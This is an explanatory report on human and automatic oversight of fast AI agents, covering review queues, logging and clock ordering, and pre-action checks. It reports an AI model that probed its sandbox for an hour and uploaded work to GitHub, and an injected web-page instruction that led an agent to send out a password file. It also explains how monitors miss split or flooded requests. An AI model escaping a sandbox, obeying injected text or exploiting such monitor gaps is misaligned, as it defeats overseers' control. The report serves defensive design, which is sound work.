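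Jarmak instead proposes testing on equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, 40 of each, and then adjusting for how common each kind is. A company could test its approval reviewers the same way by adding harmless copies of dangerous requests to the queue. If reviewers caught 36 of 40 at nine in the morning and 24 of 40 at the end of a shift, the drop would be a direct measure of fatigue. The company should run the test in the normal queue, since reviewers who know they are being tested are likely to concentrate more.

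Sending people fewer requests gives them more time for each decision. OpenAI, for example, generally requires employees who use Codex, its programming agent, to turn on Auto-Review, which judges potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user, 日本時事新聞 reports. But according to Mitchell and colleagues, people lose the ability to step in effectively when they rarely have to, so a reviewer who sees one request a week may still handle it badly.

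Even an alert reviewer can miss harm that no single request reveals. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, then used it to upload work to the code-sharing site GitHub. At 1.5 seconds per action, the model could have taken 2,400 actions in that hour, and many of them might have looked like ordinary debugging to someone approving them one at a time. OpenAI concluded that safeguards for long-running agents have to cover the whole sequence of actions as well as each one. People are also slow at reviewing whole sequences, because they have to read more before they can decide.

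### Better support for people, or automatic enforcement?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should treat the needs of overseers as seriously as an agent's abilities. They want agents to pause at well-chosen points, with displays that help people catch up on what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep them practising the work they supervise. The last proposal responds to a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails.

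They also warn of a feedback loop through training. AI companies commonly train models on human feedback, so if people approve actions without reading them, a model trained on those approvals may learn that the actions were acceptable.

The first argument for automatic enforcement is speed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as a possible failure of systems with many agents. Better displays might cut a decision from 30 minutes to five, but a single agent would still take 200 actions in those five minutes, and 300 agents would take 60,000. If people write a rule in advance and software enforces it before each action, no one has to make that decision while the agent is running. A team could spend a week debating whether agents may ever delete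 backups, and software could then apply the answer to millions of actions with no extra delay.

Automatic enforcement can mean a fixed rule, such as a blocked network connection, or a judgement by another AI model. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about the second. They argue that AI produces so much output that reviewers must either approve it without proper scrutiny or hand the review to more agents, and that people may eventually lose track of which goals the agents pursue and why. A fixed rule avoids most of this problem, but it only covers cases that somebody anticipated.

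Automatic enforcement has the stronger case for decisions made within seconds. Mitchell and colleagues are more persuasive about the slower work that remains, such as writing the rules, deciding unusual requests and checking what the filters discard. People lose the skills for this work when they stop handling real cases. Someone who hasn't looked at an agent's work for a year will probably write poor rules for it. Reviewing the week's 50 transcripts could therefore be useful practice, whatever they reveal.

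Jarmak proposes moving work from people to software gradually. A company extends an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of action, and success in one class doesn't count as evidence for another. An agent might be allowed to edit test files without approval after hundreds of clean edits, but would still have to ask before sending its first email. Some actions would always need approval. This would reduce approval requests where human review adds least, but it works poorly for rare and severe actions, since an agent may never perform enough of them to establish a record.

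### What makes a review window safe

A review window protects best when the system holds the action until a person decides. Holding only works if the decision controls whether the action runs. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, in which somebody can record a rejection but the action can still run, from an effective gate, which connects the decision to the software that carries out the action. A company can find out which it has by submitting a harmless request, rejecting it, and checking whether the action still runs.

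Unanswered requests must also count as refused. Suppose a system automatically approves any request that nobody answers within ten minutes, so that agents don't sit idle. If a group of agents submits 60 requests at once, a reviewer who needs two minutes for each will decide five, and the other 55 will go through unread. Agents could cause this by accident, or an attacker could cause it on purpose. If unanswered requests lapse instead, submitting 60 at once delays useful work, but none go through without review.

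Refusing can do harm. An agent may be asking to close a security hole, or may be halfway through moving records from one database to another. Whoever designs the window should decide beforehand what happens if no answer comes, and may need to allow a few safe actions, such as undoing the half-finished change, without approval.

If the system can't hold an action, reviewers need to be able to reverse it. With after-the-fact monitoring, they often can't. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, warns that an action may already be complete before the monitor flags a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. It advises the person responsible to compare what the agent did with the intended work and review any changes already made. This review may be enough if the agent deleted a file that has a backup, but not if data has left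 the company.

Actions have to stay reversible for longer than the slowest reviews take. With 27 items an hour, the reviewer in the earlier example takes 20 minutes on average, but one item in twenty takes more than an hour. If a cloud provider keeps deleted data for an hour, about 5% of bad deletions would become permanent before the review was finished, even if the reviewer never made a mistake. With 29 items an hour, the share rises to 37%. A retention period of several days would also cover nights and weekends.

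### What the EU AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs, intervene, and override or reverse a result. The article also calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

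Article 14 sets no time limit, unlike the EU's trading rules, which require an alert within five seconds. A provider could arguably comply with a stop button that takes 35 seconds to work, or one that works instantly but nobody presses for an hour. Regulators could object because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but they would have to argue each case on its facts.

The article does require review before action in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration and border work where the requirement would be disproportionate.

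A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Mitchell and colleagues want something similar from employers, although they doubt that overseers can realistically meet such expectations at every decision.

Many fast agents fall outside these rules. The high-risk category covers areas such as hiring, credit, education and critical infrastructure, and a general programming agent normally isn't in it. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to the test from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

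The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Anyone planning around the original date may want to check whether the postponement covers their system.

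### Reporting the time to review and patch

No law yet requires AI companies to publish their review times in a common format. Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures. They propose that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set up a task force to write a minimum standard. One of their measures, time-to-review-and-patch, covers the same three delays as the exposure formula.

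Existing figures are hard to compare without such a standard. OpenAI's earlier monitor reviewed an agent's work within 30 minutes of completion, according to IT Brief Australia, while the company's August target of 30 minutes starts when the system surfaces a concern. If an agent did something harmful at the start of a six-hour task, the earlier monitor might not review it until six and a half hours later. An agent acting every 1.5 seconds could take more than 14,000 further actions before the task ended. Anthropic's counts of 100,000 flags and 50 reviews don't show how long any flag waited.

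An average would also hide the cases that matter most. In the queue with 27 arrivals an hour, a company could truthfully report an average of 20 minutes while more than a fifth of its decisions missed a 30-minute deadline. Reporting the median, the slowest 5% and the share of flags that no person ever read would be more useful. Separate figures for weekends and the number of agents that kept working during each delay would also help.

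Companies could still improve their figures without improving safety. Staff can shorten reviews by dismissing alerts quickly, and a stricter filter removes difficult cases before timing begins. Publishing the results of tests with planted dangerous requests would make both easier to spot. OpenAI's report of the 20 September incident is a good model for publishing timings, because it gave separate times for detection, the start of human review and the stop. Reporting only the 18 minutes before human review began would have left out more than two hours.

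## What must logs record so that fast actions can be reconstructed?

The timings a company publishes after an incident are only as accurate as the logs they come from. A log is a list of records that software writes as it works, usually with a timestamp and a short description of each event. If a person acts every 30 seconds, the timestamps put the records in the right order even when a clock is a second off. Fast software produces records so close together that a tiny clock error can reverse their order, and an investigator may then blame the wrong agent.

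### How a log loses the order of events

Some logs record the time only to the nearest second, so a script that performs 1,000 operations a second writes 1,000 records with the same timestamp. The records' position within one file still shows their order. But investigators usually merge logs from several machines and sort them by time, and sorting can't show the order of records with the same timestamp.

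Finer timestamps help only if the clocks are synchronized. If an agent sends a command to a database on another machine whose clock is 50 milliseconds behind, the logs can show the database receiving the command before the agent sent it.

| Event | Actual time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine sends a command to delete a table | 12:00:00.000 | 12:00:00.000 |
| The database deletes the table | 12:00:00.010 | 11:59:59.960 |
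| The agent's machine receives the confirmation | 12:00:00.020 | 12:00:00.020 |

The database's clock is 50 milliseconds behind the agent's, so the merged log shows the table being deleted 40 milliseconds before the agent requested the deletion. An investigator could reasonably conclude that something else deleted the table. Recording the timestamps to nine decimal places would not correct the clock error.

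The logged order flips whenever the clocks differ by more than the time between cause and effect. A 50-millisecond error won't scramble the decisions of a single agent that decides every 1.5 seconds, but it can scramble a command and its effect, the operations of a script that runs across several machines, or the actions of agents working in parallel. Three hundred agents that each act every 1.5 seconds together take an average of ten actions in 50 milliseconds.

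Records can also arrive late. Suppose a network fault holds back ten minutes of an agent's records and then delivers all 400 at once. A monitor that goes by arrival time would register 400 actions in a moment and might misclassify the agent as a script. The trading programs in Johnson's example may have made the same error by treating a batch of delayed price reports as a burst of activity. Johnson also warns that delays in such fast networks may not be independent, so a monitor can't rely on them to average out.

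### Numbering events instead of timing them

The simplest remedy is for each machine to give its records sequence numbers, which preserve their order however coarse the timestamps are. A gap in the numbers also shows that a record is missing, as when record 43 follows record 41. Losing the most recent records leaves no gap, so detecting that loss requires the machine to regularly report the last number it used. Sequence numbers also can't show whether record 41 on one machine came before record 12 on another.

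Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, solved that problem without relying on the time of day. In Lamport's definition, event *a* happened before event *b* if any of these is true:

- Both took place in the same process, and *a* came earlier.
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

If none of these conditions holds, neither event happened before the other, whatever their timestamps. In the example, the command happened before the deletion because the database had to receive the command first.

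Lamport's logical clocks turn this relation into numbers. Each machine keeps a counter, adds one for every event, and includes the current value in every message it sends. A machine that receives a message updates its own counter:

**new counter = max(own counter, counter in the message) + 1**

Suppose the counter on the agent's machine is at 7 and the database's is at 3. Sending the command is event 8. The database takes the larger of 3 and 8, adds one, and records the receipt as event 9. It records the deletion as event 10, so the deletion has a higher number than the command even though its timestamp is earlier.

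A lower number doesn't prove that an event came first, though. A backup job numbered 5 on a third machine could have run at the same moment as the deletion or an hour later. To determine whether the backup job could have affected the deletion, an investigator needs a vector clock, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s.

With a vector clock, each machine keeps a counter for every machine, which shows how many of that machine's events it could know about. A machine that receives a message takes the larger value for each entry and then adds one to its own. If the three machines had never communicated before, the entries for the agent's machine, the database and the backup machine would be:

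- sending the command: (8, 0, 0)
- deleting the table: (8, 5, 0)
- running the backup job: (0, 0, 5)

No entry in the command's clock is larger than the matching entry in the deletion's clock, so the command happened before the deletion. The deletion and the backup job each have an entry larger than the other's matching entry, so neither could have influenced the other through the messages these clocks track.

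Vector clocks grow with the number of agents. At eight bytes a counter, 300 agents would add 2,400 bytes to every message, and the 30,000 agents that Anthropic runs at once would add 240,000 bytes, far more than most messages contain. A company could reduce this by sending only the counters that have changed, or by keeping separate clocks for groups of agents that never communicate with one another.

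Logical and vector clocks also don't measure elapsed time. An investigator can't use them to determine how long an agent ran after an alert or whether staff met a 30-minute deadline, so a log still needs timestamps.

### What an agent could have known

The order of events matters when investigators want to know whether an agent ignored a warning. Bollig (2026) argues in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* that monitors should not treat a group of agents as if it produced a single sequential log. An agent can act only on information that has reached it, and information logged before it acted may not have reached it in time.

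Bollig gives the example of three agents that handle a change to a program. One runs tests, one looks for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge the change. The required tests pass, and the committer receives the result. A later test fails, but the committer merges the change before news of the failure arrives. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so the committer appears to have ignored it.

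Bollig's system, an extension of the ZipperGen framework, uses vector clocks to work out the latest state of each reviewing agent that the committer could know about. The committer may merge only if the tests have passed and the security check has cleared the change, and it can see no later test failure or critical security problem. Both results must also be for the version it is about to merge, since an approval may belong to an older one. The committer's software checks these conditions before the merge and blocks it if they aren't met. The workflow can then request another test or refer the matter to someone else. Bollig gives a computer-checked proof that the locally computed answer always matches the rule's formal definition.

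The rule still allows the merge in the example, although the change is faulty. Bollig acknowledges this and says that a stricter policy has to make the committer wait until all the checks have finished. Waiting delays the merge, and teams presumably run the checks in parallel to save time.

Vector clocks probably work best for agents that communicate only through the framework. OpenAI's agents, for example, coordinated through their own message board in July 2026, so vector clocks attached to their approved messages would have shown most of those agents as unrelated. A language model can also receive a test failure and overlook it. The log can at least show that the committer had received the message, which distinguishes overlooking it from never receiving it.

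### Clock rules for traders

Logical clocks work only if every machine passes its counters along, which rival trading firms have little reason to do for each other. Regulators instead require accurate physical clocks, with tighter standards for faster trading.

The Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published the current EU rules in November 2025 as Delegated Regulation 2025/1155, and the clock requirements have applied since 2 March 2026. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), clocks used for high-frequency trading may differ from Coordinated Universal Time by at most 100 microseconds. Clocks used for voice trading, where people agree trades by speaking, may be off by up to one second, which is 10,000 times as much. The annexes have no row for algorithmic trading that is slower than high-frequency trading, so its limit is unclear.

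The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) gives two reasons for requiring finer timestamps for high-frequency trading than for voice trading. A venue may receive several thousand high-frequency orders in a second, but seldom more than one voice trade. People also take time to agree a voice trade and then record it, so a finer timestamp wouldn't make the record more accurate.

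US brokers and exchanges report their orders and trades to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared database for regulators. The CAT NMS Plan's *Standards for Self Reporting Deviations of Clock Synchronization Standards to FINRA CAT* (2020, last updated in March 2025) sets out the clock rules. Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of the US national atomic clock, and brokers within 50 milliseconds. For orders handled manually, the limit for both is one second. FINRA, which oversees brokers, also states their limit in its rule *6820. Clock Synchronization*.

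If two clocks may each be off by up to a given amount, their timestamps show which of two events came first only when the timestamps differ by more than twice that amount. The table applies this rule to a stream of 1,500 events a second, Knight Capital's average rate.

| Clock | Largest error allowed | Difference that proves the order | Events within that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-frequency trading; US exchanges | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds | 0.3 |
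| US brokers, electronic orders | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 150 |
| EU voice trading; US manual orders | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3,000 |

The last row is no cause for alarm, because people place telephone orders far more slowly than 1,500 a second. The limit for US brokers is more questionable. It is 500 times as loose as the EU limit for high-frequency firms, and the machines in the example above, with clocks 50 milliseconds apart, could both comply with it. A US exchange's own clock gives a much better record of the sequence of orders once they arrive, so the uncertainty mainly affects the record of what brokers did beforehand.

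Brokers used to be allowed one second for electronic orders too. FINRA proposed the tighter limit because trading had become faster, according to the Federal Register (2016). In *Regulatory Notice 14-47*, FINRA called 50 milliseconds the best option for surveillance of high-frequency and algorithmic trading, but acknowledged that firms might find it more burdensome than 100 or 200.

The SEC now proposes to take over the audit trail from the exchanges and keep the limits of 50 milliseconds and one second for firms. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

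Two of these requirements would also suit agent logs. Brokers must report a clock that drifts by 100 milliseconds, or that exceeds the normal limit ten times in 24 hours, so that regulators know which data may be unreliable. If a company recorded each machine's clock error, an investigator would know which parts of a merged log to distrust. EU venues and traders must also identify the exact point in their systems where they apply timestamps and show that this point does not change.

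A single agent action, such as running a slow test suite, can take a while. In Modgil's timing runs, the software recorded the time after each tool had returned its result. With only one timestamp per action, investigators can't separate the model's thinking time from the tool's running time. Recording both the start and the end of each action lets them do so, and also leaves a trace of any action that never finishes.

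### Linking actions to decisions

Even a correctly ordered log may not show who was responsible. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes 500,000 records. The database log lists every deletion in the right order, all under the account the script used. The investigator still needs to know which agent wrote the script, what the agent was responding to, and who had started it.

Each record therefore needs identifiers for the agent, for the model output that led to the action, and for whatever launched the agent. If the script attaches the same decision identifier to every deletion, the 500,000 records trace to a single decision. The identifier also links those deletions to the single entry in the agent's tool-call log.

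OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, provides much of this structure. It divides work into "spans", each with a start time, an end time, its own identifier and that of the span that launched it. In 2025 its conventions for AI, which were still in development, had fields for the agent, the conversation, the model, the number of tokens and the tool call. Recording prompts and responses was optional, since these can be long and contain private data. By default, a log might therefore show that an agent used its command line for two seconds, but not whether it listed files or deleted them.

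The links also break easily, because a script carries the identifier of the decision behind it only if someone has built software to pass the identifier on. A script that an agent wrote a minute ago probably has no such software.

Logs can also omit the agent's reasons. Many people would find it easy to log an agent's actions with Claude Code hooks, small programs that users attach to run at set moments. But hooks do not receive the model's reasoning, as Modgil points out, so these logs would not include it. That would have been a serious loss in the OpenAI investigation, where the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning.

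### Missing and sampled records

The public coding runs in Modgil's study had no timestamps, and Modgil found no way to recover them. Estimates based on the length of the agents' text gave a median of 1.1 to 4.4 seconds between actions, depending on the assumed writing speed. The runs preserve the order of the actions, which is all a step-based monitor needs, but anyone testing a time-based monitor on them has to invent the intervals, as Modgil did.

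The other gap was in a logging hook that Modgil released for Claude Code users. Claude Code triggers one kind of event after a tool call succeeds and another after it fails. The hook responded only to the first, so it never recorded failed commands. Modgil has since fixed the hook, and the gap did not affect the study's own timings.

A gap like this would disable any monitor that looks for errors. CUSUM's sum would stay at zero, and Threshold Random Walk would class every source as harmless. The gap would also make the agent look slower. If an agent acts every 1.5 seconds and fails three times in ten, the log would show actions about 2.1 seconds apart on average. Sequence numbers assigned by the hook wouldn't have exposed the loss, because the hook didn't run after a failure, so the software that issues the actions has to assign the numbers.

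Companies also deliberately discard records to save on storage. If a company keeps a random 1% of its agents' runs, it has a 1% chance of keeping the one that did harm. If it instead keeps a random 10% of individual records, it has a 1% chance of keeping both the record of an agent reading a customer file and the record of the email that leaked it. Sampling also slows detection, because a detector that triggers after four failed attempts would trigger after about 40 on average if it received only a tenth of them.

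Some systems wait until a task ends and then keep only the records that show errors or unusual delays. This helps engineers fix slow or broken software, but it can discard records that a security team needs. The deletion at PocketOS was a quick, successful request, so such a filter might well have discarded the record of it. A safer way to reduce log volume would be to sample routine reads and keep the record of every deletion, permission change and outgoing message.

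### Why late delivery delays every alarm

A monitor that reads a log cannot detect an action until the record arrives, so the time to detect in the exposure formula can't be shorter than the delivery delay, however good the detector is.

Cloud service logs can arrive several minutes after the actions they record. Amazon's documentation for CloudTrail, which records requests to its cloud, has given an average delay of about five minutes, without guaranteeing it. In five minutes, a script running 1,000 operations a second performs 300,000. A monitor that checks the log once an hour can add up to an hour to the delay.

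Putting records in order takes longer when some arrive late. Suppose 99% of records arrive within five minutes and the rest within fifteen. A monitor that looks for a series of actions, such as a file read followed by an email, can act after five minutes and risk missing part of the series, or it can wait fifteen. If the records have sequence numbers, the monitor has to wait only when a number is missing.

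Much faster delivery is possible. The EU is setting up "consolidated tapes", which combine prices from many trading venues. The European Commission requires data on shares to reach the tape's operator in less than 50 milliseconds, and data on bonds in less than 500. At 1,500 events a second, 75 events occur in 50 milliseconds. The tape's messages consist of a few standard fields, whereas an agent's record may include pages of text. But a monitor could start with only the identifiers, the tool's name, the command and the time, and receive the rest later.

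## Which checks should run on a clock, which on a count, and which before every action?

A blocking check doesn't have to wait for log records, but it can't replace monitors that run on a clock or count actions. Most operators will need all three, because each fails in different situations.

| | Time-based monitor | Step-based monitor | Blocking check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The agent keeps roughly the pace the engineer expected | The log contains every step, and steps are comparable | Harm is recognisable from the request, before it runs |
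| What it catches | Silence, expired permissions, harm that grows with waiting | Repeated errors, loops and totals, at any speed | A single harmful action |
| How it fails | The agent speeds up or slows down | The agent hangs, or one step has thousands of effects | Each action looks harmless alone, or no rule covers it |
| What it costs | Retuning whenever the pace changes | Complete logs, and some harmful actions before the alarm | A delay on every action, and some false refusals |

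### What only a clock can detect

A step-based monitor updates only when the agent does something. If the agent hangs while waiting for a reply that never comes, the monitor's score is the same after six hours as after six seconds. Detecting the hang requires a timer that allows for slow models. Claude Opus 5.5 can take more than ten minutes to begin an answer, so a one-minute limit between actions would raise a false alarm. The software that runs the agent could instead send a signal every ten seconds to confirm that it is still working, with a separate time limit for the whole task.

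Harm can also grow while the agent does nothing. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that puts water on to boil and then leaves to fetch a parcel. The safety rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each action is harmless by itself, and the danger comes from the time that passes afterwards. An agent that rents a hundred cloud servers and then waits causes a similar problem, because the bill keeps growing without any new action to count.

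Credentials also need to expire after a set time. If an access key expires only after 1,000 uses, a thief can steal it, wait a year and still use it. Reid and colleagues also recommend time limits on agents themselves. When an operator shuts down an agent that has launched others, those sub-agents may keep running unnoticed, and a time limit stops them even if nobody knows they exist.

But time limits are a poor way to limit the number of actions. A key that expires after an hour still lets an agent that acts every 1.5 seconds take 2,400 actions, or a script running 1,000 operations a second perform 3.6 million.

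### What counts as one step?

Step-based designs avoid the dependence on speed, but the engineer has to decide what a step is. *ProbGuard* defines it in two ways. In its household tests, a step is one decision by the agent, which has no fixed length. In its driving tests, a step is one 100-millisecond cycle of the car's control software, so counting steps is effectively measuring time. One traffic rule gives the car 100 steps, or ten seconds, to move off after the light turns green. If a slower computer took 200 milliseconds per cycle, the same rule would allow twenty seconds.

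For an agent that works on a computer, there are three natural places to count:

| Where the monitor counts | A script that deletes 500,000 records | What the count suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's decision | 1 | Loops and spending | Several tool calls requested at once, and everything a script does |
| The tool call | 1 | Repeated errors, and checks before an action | Effects below the tool |
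| The system that carries out the effect | 500,000 | Deletions, payments and records read | Which agent decided, and why |

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, recorded an agent's exchanges with its model and the events in the operating system. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a programming agent to send a password file to an outside server. The attack produced 521 low-level events, which their software merged into 37. A limit of 100 events would have stopped the agent if it applied to the low-level events, but not if it applied to the merged ones.

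Linking the two levels is difficult when many agents share a machine. *AgentSight* links them partly by timing, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response. Three hundred agents that each act every 1.5 seconds would together take 20 to 100 actions in that window. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, warn that matching by timestamp alone can attribute one agent's action to another. *AgentSight* reduces this risk by also tracing which process started which and by matching file names and commands. *ExecWeave* links a command to a process only if exactly one process fits, and otherwise leaves the cause unknown. That link can still be wrong if the true process is missing from the record.

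The slowdown from low-level recording varies widely. *AgentSight* slowed three programming jobs by an average of 2.9%, while the portable version of *ExecWeave* increased running times by 62% to 409% in its tests. The portable version also samples activity at intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and finishes between two samples. *Agent-Warden* (2026) addresses that gap by linking short-lived processes to their parents when they exit.

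A count-based check needs the right unit as well as the right place to count. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a service are running. Setting the number to ten may be routine, while setting it to zero shuts the service down, but each is one call to the same tool. Duplicate records can also inflate a count. If a logging system sends the same event seventeen times, Wong and Chen count one occurrence with seventeen pieces of evidence, whereas a simpler monitor would count seventeen actions.

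A usable definition of a step needs to specify what to count, where to count it, and which agents to include. For example, "no more than 20 actions" is ambiguous. An unambiguous version would be "no more than 20 customer records changed, as counted by the database, by all agents working on the same task."

### Counting across several agents

Counting across the group matters because, as with rate limits, separate counts can all stay low while the total grows. A count kept by the database solves this if the harm involves one shared system, but agents can also split a harmful task across different systems and user accounts.

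Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for such cases. It works in four stages:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. The system turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It adds the request to the most similar existing cluster, whichever account it came from, or starts a new cluster.
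4. If the request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has accumulated enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to refuse the request.

The third stage makes the design fast enough for live use, because comparing each request with a limited number of clusters takes far less work than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests.

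They tested the new monitor and an ordinary one on simulated traffic in which harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten or a hundred to one. At ten to one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with false alarms (refusing something in a harmless conversation) in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both with 1.5% false alarms. With looser settings, the new monitor caught 85% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, while the ordinary one caught as many only at a rate of 9%.

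Brown and colleagues measured delay in the attacker's turns rather than in seconds, so their result doesn't depend on the attacker's pace. At a ratio of a hundred to one, the monitor reduced their measure of detection time from 37.2 harmful turns to 25.4, which is an improvement but still a lot of turns.

The test is fairly strong evidence that pooling helps, but weak evidence of how well it would work at a large AI company, where harmless conversations may outnumber attacks by far more than a hundred to one. Pooling's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. In one test stream of 27,200 harmless conversations, a 1.5% false-alarm rate means about 400 wrongly interrupted users. An early version also kept ambiguous examples in its clusters for too long, which raised the false-alarm rate. A shared memory can therefore fill up with harmless events, much as a single agent's score can.

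### Rules checked before each action

Many agent programs already support blocking checks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hooks in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI that run before each tool call and hold it until the check returns a decision. The hook is outside the model, so the check still runs when a malicious web page causes the model to request a forbidden action.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing the rules. Each rule has an event, a condition and a response. In one example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the agent has to ask the user first.

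The researchers tested the rules on 750 risky programming requests, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. Their published results add up to 422 attempts by the agent to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, which matches the results if you exclude two kinds of risk where the code turned out not to contain the relevant flaw. When the researchers inspected the flagged programs, they judged 58 of them, about one in six, harmless and let them run.

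For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 59% to 54%. For a simulated self-driving car, they prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios. These are good results, but the researchers had written the rules for the kinds of danger tested, so the results are much weaker evidence of how well the rules would work against dangers nobody had listed.

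Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model did worse. They caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, they missed about three hazards in ten. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would stop the robot watering plants. Another didn't treat putting a kettle full of wine on the stove as a hazard.

Checking a rule's conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the programming agent and 1.11 for the robot. Those figures don't include the time the response takes, such as the wait for a person's approval.

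### Predicting danger one step ahead

*ProbGuard* is designed to intervene earlier than a fixed rule, which usually acts when a violation is about to happen. It describes the situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, and uses past runs to estimate how often each situation leads to another. In one example, 31 of the 184 transitions observed when the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off (17%) led to the stove being on. The software uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if it falls below a threshold.

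The household tests show how much useful work a strict threshold can cost:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent prevented nearly all the unsafe runs, but also more than four fifths of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Warning the agent let it change its plan, so it still completed far more tasks. Warnings work only if the agent heeds them, so they suit mistakes better than deliberate misbehaviour.

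In the driving tests, the software raised no false alarms on safe trips at a threshold of 0.3, but the false alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At 0.3, it gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds' warning, depending on the scenario. The calculation took about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warning would have come too late to use. *ProbGuard* suggests running the calculation only every half second to a second, which could also use up the warnings of 0.34 and 0.77 seconds in two other scenarios.

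For the household robot, a fresh calculation took 430 milliseconds, which would add more than a quarter to a 1.5-second step. Calculating the answers in advance cut this to between 5 and 50 milliseconds. The estimates came from only 30 past runs per task, but a formal guarantee would need at least 530. They may also need replacing when the agent gets a new model, since the new model may change how often the agent moves from one situation to another.

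### What an 8.3-millisecond check can judge

The fastest check isn't necessarily the most valuable. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a firewall that examines each tool call and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. For an agent that acts every 1.5 seconds, the median delay is about half a percent of the time between actions.

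Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set. Even if those were a random sample of attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. It also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, an agent acting every 1.5 seconds would meet a false alarm about every two minutes. Nian and colleagues conclude that such checks are practical, but they don't claim that one layer makes agents safe.

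The delay also adds up inside a script. A script that runs 500,000 database operations at one millisecond each takes about eight minutes. If each operation needs its own 8.3-millisecond check, the script takes about 78 minutes. The operator will probably want to check the script once instead and limit its total effect.

Fast checks are often fast because they examine very little. The text filter in *Governed MCP* (2026) takes an average of 7.5 microseconds, about a thousandth of Aegis's delay, and by itself catches roughly 13 of 50 hostile prompts. *AgentTrust* (2026) checks calls against 170 rules within a few milliseconds. On its own set of 300 scenarios, its verdicts were right 95% of the time, but its risk ratings were right only 74% of the time. The lower figure matters more if the risk rating determines which requests go to a person.

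Many systems combine a fast check with a slower one, and the order determines what happens to mistakes. In *Governed MCP*, calls that pass the text filter go on to a model-based check. The second check can catch harmful calls that the filter misses, but harmless calls must wait for both. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) does the reverse. It plans once per task, compares each call with the plan using ordinary code, and consults a reasoning model only about calls that don't fit. This makes harmless calls quick to check, but the reasoning model never examines a harmful call that fits the plan.

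A check can't determine whether an agent followed a rule if the system doesn't record the facts the rule depends on. For example, a rule may require a manager's approval before a refund, but the system may not record approvals. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable, because no amount of other records can show whether the agent complied. The operator has to decide in advance what the system should do in such cases, and for a refund the safer choice is to refuse it.

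### A design for 20 unreviewed actions

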